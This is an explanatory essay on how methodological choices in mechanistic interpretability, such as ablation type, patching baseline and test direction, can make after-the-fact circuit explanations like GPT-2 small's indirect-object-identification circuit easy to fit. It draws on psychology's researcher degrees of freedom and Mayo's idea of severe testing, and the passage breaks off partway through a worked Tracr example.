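# How Analysts' Choices Make After-the-Fact Circuit Explanations Easy to Fit

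## What a circuit explanation claims and how it is tested

A circuit explanation is an account of how a neural network produces one particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. It identifies a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. It usually also describes, in terms people can understand, what each part of the circuit does and how the parts work together. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers build nearly all of them after the fact, when the network has been trained and already shows the behaviour. The analyst works backwards from the output to the parts that seem responsible, deciding what to remove, what to put in its place and how to score the result.

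### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

At each token position the model holds a vector of numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer then adds to it twice. Attention heads come first, and they move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and adds up "value" vectors in proportion to those weights. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with large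 weights. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $h_0$ is the initial encoding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP block in layer $k$.

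Because of this sum, an analyst can treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, the attention heads and MLP blocks. Each component's input is the initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A circuit keeps a small fraction of these edges.

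### Activation patching and ablation

To find out which parts of the graph a behaviour depends on, analysts intervene while the model is running. The basic tool is activation patching, which copies an activation (the vector that a component outputs on a given input) from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

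1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the analyst stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the analyst overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

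If "Paris" comes back in the patched run, the component probably carries information that separates the two prompts. The usual way to put a number on this is the logit difference (LD), the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale the effect of a patch as follows:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

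A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The analyst repeats the procedure for every head or layer and looks for the ones that stand out.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a city, so a component that registers "a city comes next" has much the same output in both runs, and patching misses it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of the copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. In the paper's toy example, two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third needs correct signals from both, restoring A alone does nothing because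 B is still corrupted, yet corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If a correct signal from either one is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does nothing because B still supplies a correct signal.

Ablation is a broader term than patching. It means replacing the activation of a component or an edge during a run so that it no longer carries its usual information. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from another prompt, so corrupting a clean run by patching is one kind of ablation. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what a single receiver gets.

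### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The standard example of a circuit explanation comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied a task they named indirect object identification (IOI), in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects that are each one token long.

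| Order of names | Example prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC | When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to | none |

In the ABBA and BABA prompts, A is the indirect object and B is the subject, whose name appears twice. The ABC prompts are the contrast set, or patching baseline. They keep the sentence frames but use three unrelated names, so no name repeats and no answer is correct.

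Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Both measures compare only the two names, not the rest of the vocabulary. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of about 80%.

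Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one head sends to one chosen receiver while holding the other heads at their original values. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, using activations from ABC prompts as replacements, and found three in layers 9 and 10 whose replacement sharply cut the logit difference. Four earlier heads turned out to affect the queries of those three, and another group supplied information to those four. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

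| Class | Heads | Role in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
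| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

According to the explanation behind the table, the model follows a three-step algorithm: it finds all the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The negative name movers do not fit this algorithm neatly. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

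### The 87% figure

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. To measure it, Wang and colleagues ran the model on IOI prompts and ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, replacing each activation with its mean over ABC prompts. They used a mean rather than zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation, which is perhaps why zero ablation gave them noisy results. They averaged over ABC prompts because a mean over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of every IOI prompt. They took the mean separately for each template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

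The ablation also depended on token position. The circuit includes each head only at particular positions, so a name mover head, for instance, keeps its real activation at the end of the prompt and is set to the mean activation everywhere else.

The score is the percentage of the logit difference recovered, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out explicitly. With $C$ for the ablated model, in which only the circuit is intact, $M$ for the full model, and averages over the prompts:

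$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{logit}_C(\text{right}) - \text{logit}_C(\text{wrong})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{logit}_M(\text{right}) - \text{logit}_M(\text{wrong})\right]} \times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit separates the two names as far as the full model does. Above 100%, the circuit separates them further, and below zero, it scores the wrong name higher. The IOI circuit fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 87%. This score was measured using mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions, and Miller and colleagues found that it changes considerably under other procedures.

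Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact when they tested the circuit. In a separate check, removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference when the MLP blocks are working, which is a weaker result than "26 heads perform the task" might suggest.

### Three claims in one explanation

A paper that presents a circuit may claim that the circuit's parts matter, that they suffice, or that they carry out a particular algorithm. Papers often make all three claims, but the evidence for them comes from different experiments.

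To show that the parts matter, an analyst ablates them and checks that the behaviour suffers. Redundancy can hide a part's importance in this test. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, which is how they discovered the backup name movers. Someone who ran only that experiment would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each head after removing some of the others, typically the rest of its class. For every head in the circuit, they found a setting in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and some of the heads contribute very little.

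The faithfulness score tests whether the circuit's parts are sufficient for the behaviour. It measures how much of the behaviour survives, on the chosen prompts and metric, when the circuit keeps its real activations and the ablated parts outside it do not. It cannot show that every part is needed, since the entire network would score 100%. It also cannot identify one circuit as the right one. Wang and colleagues also scored a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and a few heads with blurry attention patterns. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

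Their case for the larger circuit therefore rested on a further test, completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the circuit and the full model should still agree after the same heads are ablated in both. The naïve circuit did badly when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, whereas the 26-head circuit did well. But when they used a greedy search to choose which heads to remove, the gap between the 26-head circuit and the full model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, and the naïve circuit did about equally badly. This is substantial evidence that even the larger circuit leaves out parts that can do the task.

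The most ambitious claim is that the parts carry out a particular algorithm. The faithfulness score barely tests this claim, because the proposed algorithm plays no part in calculating the score. An analyst could swap the labels on the heads, or replace the three-step algorithm with a different one, and the same 26 heads would still recover 87%. Conmy and colleagues, who automate the search for the subgraph, accordingly treat interpreting its components as a separate, later step.

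Evidence for the algorithm has to come from experiments on what the components do. Wang and colleagues found that all three name mover heads passed a copying test on more than 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads, which signal that a name has occurred before, pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. Patching in these heads' outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position barely changed the logit difference, but patching in outputs with the position altered lowered it almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. So the duplicate token and induction heads seem to pass on mainly the position, and a faithfulness score could not have shown this.

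Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often the model scored the wrong name above the right one, from 0.7% to 23.4% of the time. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The results matched the prediction, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

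Barez and colleagues point to two more systematic ways to test an algorithm. In causal scrubbing, the analyst replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Interchange interventions test whether activations correspond to the variables of a higher-level description. If the behaviour changes when the hypothesis implies that it should not, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

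The IOI explanation meets parts of that standard. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They did not work out what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they left the role of the MLP blocks to future work.

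## Why freedom of choice makes a fit cheap

The IOI circuit's score of 87% is specific to one procedure, mean ablation of heads at particular token positions. Wang and colleagues had reasons for choosing it, but another team could have defended a different one. Psychologists have faced the same situation in their experiments and developed much of the vocabulary for it.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions made during a study, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. Researchers rarely settle all of these beforehand. More often they try several combinations and report one that worked. In roughly 30 articles, Simmons and colleagues found cut-offs for a "too slow" reaction time ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds.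 None was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them.

"False-Positive Psychology" describes a real experiment run to show that analysts' choices can produce an impossible result. According to their birth dates, students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard an instrumental track. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the song has no effect, was 0.040, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The first write-up left out that the researchers had tested 34 students rather than 20, dropped a third song, checked for significance after every ten or so participants, and picked the father's age as a control variable from a long list of measures. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

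"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) reports simulations on random data with no real effect, where a single test gives a false positive 5% of the time. Four common kinds of flexibility in collecting and analyzing data, used one at a time, raised that rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%. A researcher who used all four would get a false positive 60.7% of the time.

### The garden of forking paths

It is tempting to conclude that a researcher who ran only one analysis has nothing to worry about. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this is a mistake. They distinguish four procedures, where $y$ is the data, $T$ is the test and $\varphi$ is the set of analytic choices, or in the language of circuit research the specification:

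1. $T(y)$: only one test is possible.
2. $T(y;\varphi)$: several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
3. $T(y;\varphi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
4. $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers accused of running many tests truthfully answer that they ran only one, but wrongly infer that they must have chosen it independently of the data. One example is Beall and Tracy's study, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy combined the two colours, but a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fit their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while Durante and colleagues, in a similar study published in the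 same journal that year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy were not looking for a statistically significant result. Each decision would have seemed to them the only sensible one given their data.

Something similar could easily happen with a circuit. An analyst might replace all activations outside a candidate circuit with zeros and get an erratic score. The analyst then reads that zeros can push a model far outside its usual range of activations, and switches to mean activations. The switch is reasonable, but if zeros had given a score of 90%, the analyst might never have looked into the effects of zeros, and the paper would have reported zero ablation.

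### Fraud, noise, bias and non-uniqueness

None of this requires fraud. Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish for a significant result. Gelman and Loken regret calling such work "fishing" because the word suggests a deliberate search, so honest researchers can assume the problem does not concern them.

In psychology, flexible analysis misleads largely through noise, because small samples produce chance patterns that a researcher can pick from. Gelman and Loken say that having many possible comparisons would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. A circuit analyst can often generate thousands more prompts, but that does not remove differences caused by the choice of method. Switching from mean to zero ablation, for example, changes the quantity that the analyst is measuring, and extra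 prompts only make the estimate of each quantity more precise. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran thousands of specifications on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and found that fixing the random seed that selects the prompts removed almost none of the disagreement between specifications. The analogy with psychology is therefore imperfect, because a circuit analyst can exploit systematic differences between methods.

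Confirmation bias is people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Degrees of freedom are the choices a method leaves open, and they give that bias room to act. They can also inflate scores without it. For example, if a script tries twenty settings and keeps the best score, that score is inflated even though no one's beliefs influenced the choice.

Freedom of choice is a different problem from non-uniqueness, the possibility that several explanations of one behaviour are equally good. A network might contain redundant mechanisms, as the backup name movers suggest, so even an analyst who fixed every choice in advance could find one good explanation and miss another. And if only one explanation were true, an analyst with enough freedom could still arrive at a false one.

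### The choices open to a circuit analyst

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define how an analyst ablates a transformer to test a circuit.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks; heads with separate query, key and value inputs; single MLP neurons; features that a second network extracts |
| Target of the ablation | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
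| Replacement value | Zero, mean, an activation from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The last two choices together determine what counts as success. If the analyst corrupts a good circuit during a clean run, the behaviour should disappear, but corrupting everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not.

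The options in the table give 384 combinations, although some make no sense, such as restoring clean activations with zeros. Beyond the six choices in the table, analysts choose the prompts, when to stop searching for a circuit, and the metric, which Miller and colleagues describe as generally free.

Published work varies in these ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies, including Wang and colleagues' IOI paper and Conmy and colleagues' automated search. The other five are by Vig and colleagues on gender bias, Meng and colleagues on factual associations, Heimersheim and Janiak on Python docstrings, Hanna and colleagues on "greater than" comparisons, and Nanda and colleagues on facts about athletes. In the table below, "restore" means the researchers put clean activations into the circuit during a corrupted run, and "ablate rest" means they ablated everything outside the circuit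 during a clean run.

| Study | Granularity | Target | Replacement value | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean activation | All | Restore |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Nodes | Clean activation | Specific | Restore |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Paths to find the circuit, nodes to test it | Mean | Specific | Ablate rest |
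| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted activation | All | Ablate rest |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Nodes | Clean activation | Specific to find the circuit, all to test it | Restore |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted activation | All | Ablate rest |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted activation | Specific | Ablate rest |

No two of the seven teams used the same method, though some came close. Hanna and colleagues differ from Conmy and colleagues only in the target of the ablation, and from Nanda and colleagues only in the token positions. The teams also studied different behaviours, so some of the variation may be due to what each task required. The comparison shows that the field has no standard method, but it doesn't quite show that each team could have used any of these methods.

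Miller and colleagues think some choices have a right answer. If an analyst describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if the description specifies token positions, the test should follow them. But they write that there is often no clearly correct methodology, because different methods require the circuit to do different things. For example, zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that supplies it, while mean ablation over similar prompts leaves that information in place.

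Mahale provides evidence for a single task, IOI in GPT-2 small. He combined settings for seven analytic choices into 18,480 specifications, taking each setting from a published implementation. A careful analyst still might not defend every combination.

### What "cheap" means

A fit is cheap if the procedure would probably have produced a passing circuit and story even if the story were false, that is, if $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{story false})$ is high. This probability depends on the whole procedure, including the specifications the analyst would have tried if the first had failed.

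This idea is close to what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and, with high probability, would not have passed the test so well if it were false. A fit that is easy to get meets only the first condition. In the extreme case, the method is practically guaranteed to find agreement whether or not the claim is true, which Mayo (2018) calls "bad evidence, no test" in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*.

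Her example is a model from Duke University that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work for a patient. According to a whistleblower, the developers removed over half of the original samples and checked the model only on those that fitted it best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. One of the developers dismissed this result, saying that Baggerly and Coombes had not used his method.

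Some arithmetic shows how quickly freedom of choice can undermine a test. Suppose that a false story has a probability of 0.1 of passing under any one specification. If the analyst fixes the specification in advance, the false story passes with probability 0.1. If the analyst can choose among 20 specifications whose outcomes are independent, the probability that the story passes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

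The analyst does not need to test all 20 specifications fully. If early results show which one will work, one full test is enough, and the probability of finding a fit is still 0.88.

This probability depends heavily on how independent the 20 specifications are. If they always agree, trying all of them is the same as trying one, and the probability stays at 0.1. If they fall into four independent families whose members always agree, it is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34. Similarly, Simmons and colleagues point out that a researcher with two outcome measures gets more false positives the more weakly the measures correlate. Real specifications for testing circuits share many settings, so they presumably fall between full agreement and full independence.

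An analyst's freedom to choose the specification can greatly reduce how much confidence a pass justifies. Suppose a true explanation passes any given specification with probability 0.9, a false one passes with probability 0.1, and the reader initially thinks the explanation is as likely to be true as false. A pass on one specification fixed in advance raises the probability that the explanation is true to 0.90. If the reader learns only that it passed at least one of 20 independent specifications, the probability is only 0.53, because a false explanation would do so nearly as often as a true one. These numbers are invented, but in real cases too, a reader needs to know how the analyst chose the specification as well as the score it gave.

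Statisticians disagree about whether severity matters once the data are in. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence data provide about two hypotheses depends only on how probable the data are under each. On this view, it makes no difference whether a researcher thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the results. Mayo replies, borrowing a remark from the statistician George Barnard, that someone can always construct a hypothesis under which things had to turn out as they did, and that this hypothesis will fit the data perfectly.

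This dispute matters less for circuits than one might expect. A faithfulness score ignores the roles that the analyst assigns to the heads, so it is equally probable under rival explanations of the same heads. Even by the likelihood principle, it cannot favour one of them over another. The calculation that gave 0.53 is itself Bayesian, and only requires the reader to allow for the reported result being the best of several.

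### Accommodation and overfitting

In a related debate, philosophers of science contrast prediction with accommodation, which means building a hypothesis to fit observations already in hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. According to Douglas and Magnus's *State of the field*, the usual version of the distinction today counts evidence as a prediction if the scientist did not use it to construct the theory, even if the evidence already existed. This version suits circuit research, where the trained network exists before anyone explains it. Wang and colleagues' test with both names repeated was a prediction in this sense, while most of the 26-head circuit was an accommodation.

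It is not obvious why evidence should count for less when an explanation was built to fit it. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that this kind of fitting, called accommodation, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. The standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A sufficiently complicated polynomial will almost always pass through every point, but it will follow the random errors in the measurements and predict new ones badly. A simpler curve that misses most of the points slightly will usually predict better.

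Statistical tools can manage this trade-off without waiting for new data. The one that Hitchcock and Sober rely on, the Akaike Information Criterion, scores a model by

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower is better, so each extra parameter has to earn its place by improving the fit. Once a model does well on this criterion, Hitchcock and Sober see no further value in its having predicted anything.

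They also give a plainly harmless case of accommodation. Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She formed her hypothesis after the observation and to fit it, but this is harmless because the hypothesis has one adjustable number, and a desk of a different width would have given a different reading.

Circuit explanations differ greatly from Marsha's case. The analyst chooses which of 144 heads to include, at which positions, and which classes and roles to assign them. A verbal explanation has no obvious value of $k$, so the analyst can't use the criterion to decide whether adding another class of heads is justified. Douglas and Magnus argue that successful prediction remains a crucial supplement to such formulas even in curve fitting, partly because the formulas hold only under certain assumptions. The case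 for prediction seems even stronger for circuit explanations, since nobody can apply the formula to them.

The natural safeguard is to test a circuit on new prompts. This catches a circuit that depends on quirks of the original prompts, but not one that depends on the specification. For example, a circuit that scores high only under mean ablation may well keep scoring high on new prompts if the test also uses mean ablation.

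### The argument, premise by premise

The case for thinking that circuit explanations can be cheap has five premises:

1. Many specifications are defensible for the same behaviour.
2. Different specifications give different results.
3. The analyst sees results before settling on a specification.
4. The published account rests on one specification.
5. The analyst can adjust the story to fit whatever circuit comes out.

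If all five hold, and the specifications disagree often enough, the analyst would probably have found a passing circuit and an explanation to match it, whether or not the explanation was true.

Miller and colleagues' survey and Mahale's grid support the first premise reasonably well. They also directly support the second, since scores or circuits changed when the researchers varied the method, though mostly in small models.

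The evidence for the third premise is much weaker. In psychology, there is at least a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, cited by Simmons and colleagues, in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. For circuits, the premise is largely inferred from the fact that analysts explore a model interactively and can quickly rerun a patching experiment. Miller and colleagues conjecture that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had used different scores. Miller and colleagues' table records only the methods that researchers published, not the ones they tried first.

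In the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues mention that zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they had evidently seen how an alternative to mean ablation performed. They also had a principled objection to zero ablation, and nothing suggests that they chose mean ablation because it gave a higher score.

The third premise could also be true of the field as a whole without being true of any one analyst. If twenty teams each fix a different specification in advance, and only the teams whose circuits pass publish their results, readers see the same selection. Simmons and colleagues call this the file-drawer problem in psychology, and admit that their proposals for fuller disclosure do not solve it.

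The fourth premise fits the 87% headline figure, which rests on one specification, and the seven studies, each of which Miller and colleagues could summarise in a single row. But researchers often run additional checks, as Wang and colleagues did with their completeness tests, and the premise applies less to papers that report their results under several ablation types and metrics.

The IOI case supports the fifth premise well. Wang and colleagues kept the three-step algorithm even though the negative name movers did not fit it, and they added the backup name movers to the explanation after a surprising ablation result. Both decisions may be correct, and they were open about them.

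The third premise is the least certain. If analysts in fact choose their specifications in advance or by convention, selection does not inflate the scores. Results would still be fragile, because a different convention would have produced a different circuit, but a false story would pass no more often than the chosen test allows. The fifth premise does not depend on the third. Even under a single specification fixed in advance, an analyst who can fit a story to any circuit can produce one easily, because the score does not constrain the story.

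### A late story can be true, and exploration is legitimate

A story can be true no matter when someone thought of it. Gelman and Loken say the claims in the psychology papers they criticise are not necessarily wrong, but the evidence for them is weaker than the papers present it to be. Mayo likewise separates finding a claim improbable from finding it poorly tested, and allows that researchers can sometimes use the same data both to arrive at a claim and to test it stringently. Marsha's measurement is an example. An easy fit is a reason to give a story no credit for fitting, but a reader may still believe the story on other grounds. In the IOI case, those grounds include the copying tests on the name movers and the experiments that separated a name's position from its identity, both of which could have gone against the story.

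The other objection is that science needs exploration. Nobody could have listed the 26 heads of the IOI circuit before looking inside the model, so a rule against looking first would have prevented the discovery. The critics in psychology agree. Gelman and Loken call it completely reasonable for scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and say they have often done so themselves. Simmons and colleagues want researchers either to label exploratory work as such or to follow it with an exact replication of the design and analysis that worked.

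Replication of that kind should be easier for circuits than for psychology experiments, since analysts can usually rerun the same model on new prompts with every setting unchanged. Later work that uses a different model, ablation type and metric is a weaker check than it looks. Simmons and colleagues warn against relying on such loose replications because they let researchers make all their choices again. Their own two song experiments were a loose replication, since they used different outcome measures.

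## What replaces a removed component: ablation type and patching baseline

Wang and colleagues' 87% figure depended on two choices about what replaces a removed component, either of which can change the result on its own. The first is the ablation type, the rule that supplies the replacement. They used a mean. The second is the patching baseline, the inputs that the rule draws on. They used the ABC prompts.

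### Ablation types

| Ablation type | Replacement | What it deletes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | Nothing |
| Mean | The average activation over a set of prompts | What varies across those prompts | What they have in common |
| Resampled | The activation from one other prompt | What differs between the two prompts | What they have in common, plus details of the other prompt |
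| Noise | The activation after the analyst adds random numbers, often to the vectors that encode key words | More or less, depending on the strength of the noise | Traces of the original |
| Optimised | A constant vector, fitted so that the ablated model does as well as possible | What varies across the task's prompts | Whatever constant signal helps |

At the end of an IOI prompt, a head's output might encode both that a name comes next and which name to avoid. Replacing that output with zeros removes both pieces of information. Replacing it with a mean over ABC prompts removes only which name to avoid, because a name comes next in every ABC prompt. An activation from a single ABC prompt also preserves the information that a name comes next, but it may add some information about a name in that prompt, such as "Naomi".

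*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes total from partial ablation. In a total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt the model is reading. Zeros, means, fitted constants and activations from a randomly drawn prompt all qualify. Adding noise is partial because the result still depends on the original activation. Using an activation from a matched contrast prompt is also partial, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and so can carry information about it. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation, while many other researchers count it as resampling.

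They also distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance: deletion, where the model loses information it was using, and spoofing, where the replacement adds misleading information. With spoofing, the model may treat the prompt as a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce something incoherent. An analyst who wants to know how much a component matters is interested in deletion, but the measured drop in performance includes both.

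Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's attempt to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the activation with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_a(x),\, M(x)\right)\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output when the component's activation is $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No other total ablation can do less damage on average. Any such method picks its replacement without looking at the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. If another total ablation does more damage, Li and Janson therefore attribute the whole excess to spoofing.

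On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. By this reasoning, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation was spoofing, as was nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The ablation types also ranked components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation but 0.590 for zero ablation, so an analyst who kept the top-ranked components would often keep different ones depending on the ablation type.

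Optimal ablation still leaves choices open. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, starts each constant at the component's mean and adjusts it over up to 1,000 training steps. It minimises the model's prediction error on the task, while Li and Janson minimise the distance from the full model's output. These two targets can favour different constants when the full model makes mistakes. Fitting the constants also adds adjustable parameters. If most of a task's prompts had the same right answer, fitting could produce a constant that favours that answer, and the circuit's score would include answers the constant supplied. This is less of a worry for IOI, where the right name changes from prompt to prompt.

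### Direction and set

Each of the two directions can be applied to the circuit or to its complement (everything outside it), which gives four tests, some harder to pass than others.

Suppose a model produces a behaviour through two components in sequence. Component A finds the relevant name and sends it to component B, which writes it to the output. The true circuit includes both, but an analyst proposes B alone.

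| Run | Intervention | A good circuit passes if | Result for B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Passes |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns | Passes |
| Clean | Corrupt the complement | The behaviour survives | Fails, because B now gets the wrong name from A |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The behaviour stays absent | Fails, because B now gets the right name from A |

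B passes the second test because its stored clean activation already contains the name that A found. Miller and colleagues similarly point out that restoring a circuit in a corrupted run lets the clean signal travel along edges outside the circuit, whereas corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run confines the signal to the circuit. A alone, an incomplete circuit, would also pass the first two tests and fail the last two.

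Of the seven studies compared, three used the second test and four used the third. A circuit that passed the second test has met a lower standard than one that passed the third, at least when its parts are arranged in a chain. Each test also misses different errors. The first can show that a circuit lacks a backup component, because the behaviour would survive when the circuit is corrupted. It cannot detect superfluous parts, because corrupting more components than necessary still destroys the behaviour.

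### One edge, two correct circuits

When two ablation types disagree about a trained model, it can be hard to tell whether one is wrong, because nobody knows the true circuit for certain. Miller and colleagues avoid this problem with a model built using Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs at each position the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

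The model works as follows:

1. The first MLP block reads each letter from the input and marks whether it is an "x".
2. An attention head in the second layer receives these marks from the MLP block.
3. The same head receives the position of each letter along an edge that comes directly from the input.
4. Using the positions to tell which letters have already occurred, the head averages their marks and sends the result to the output.

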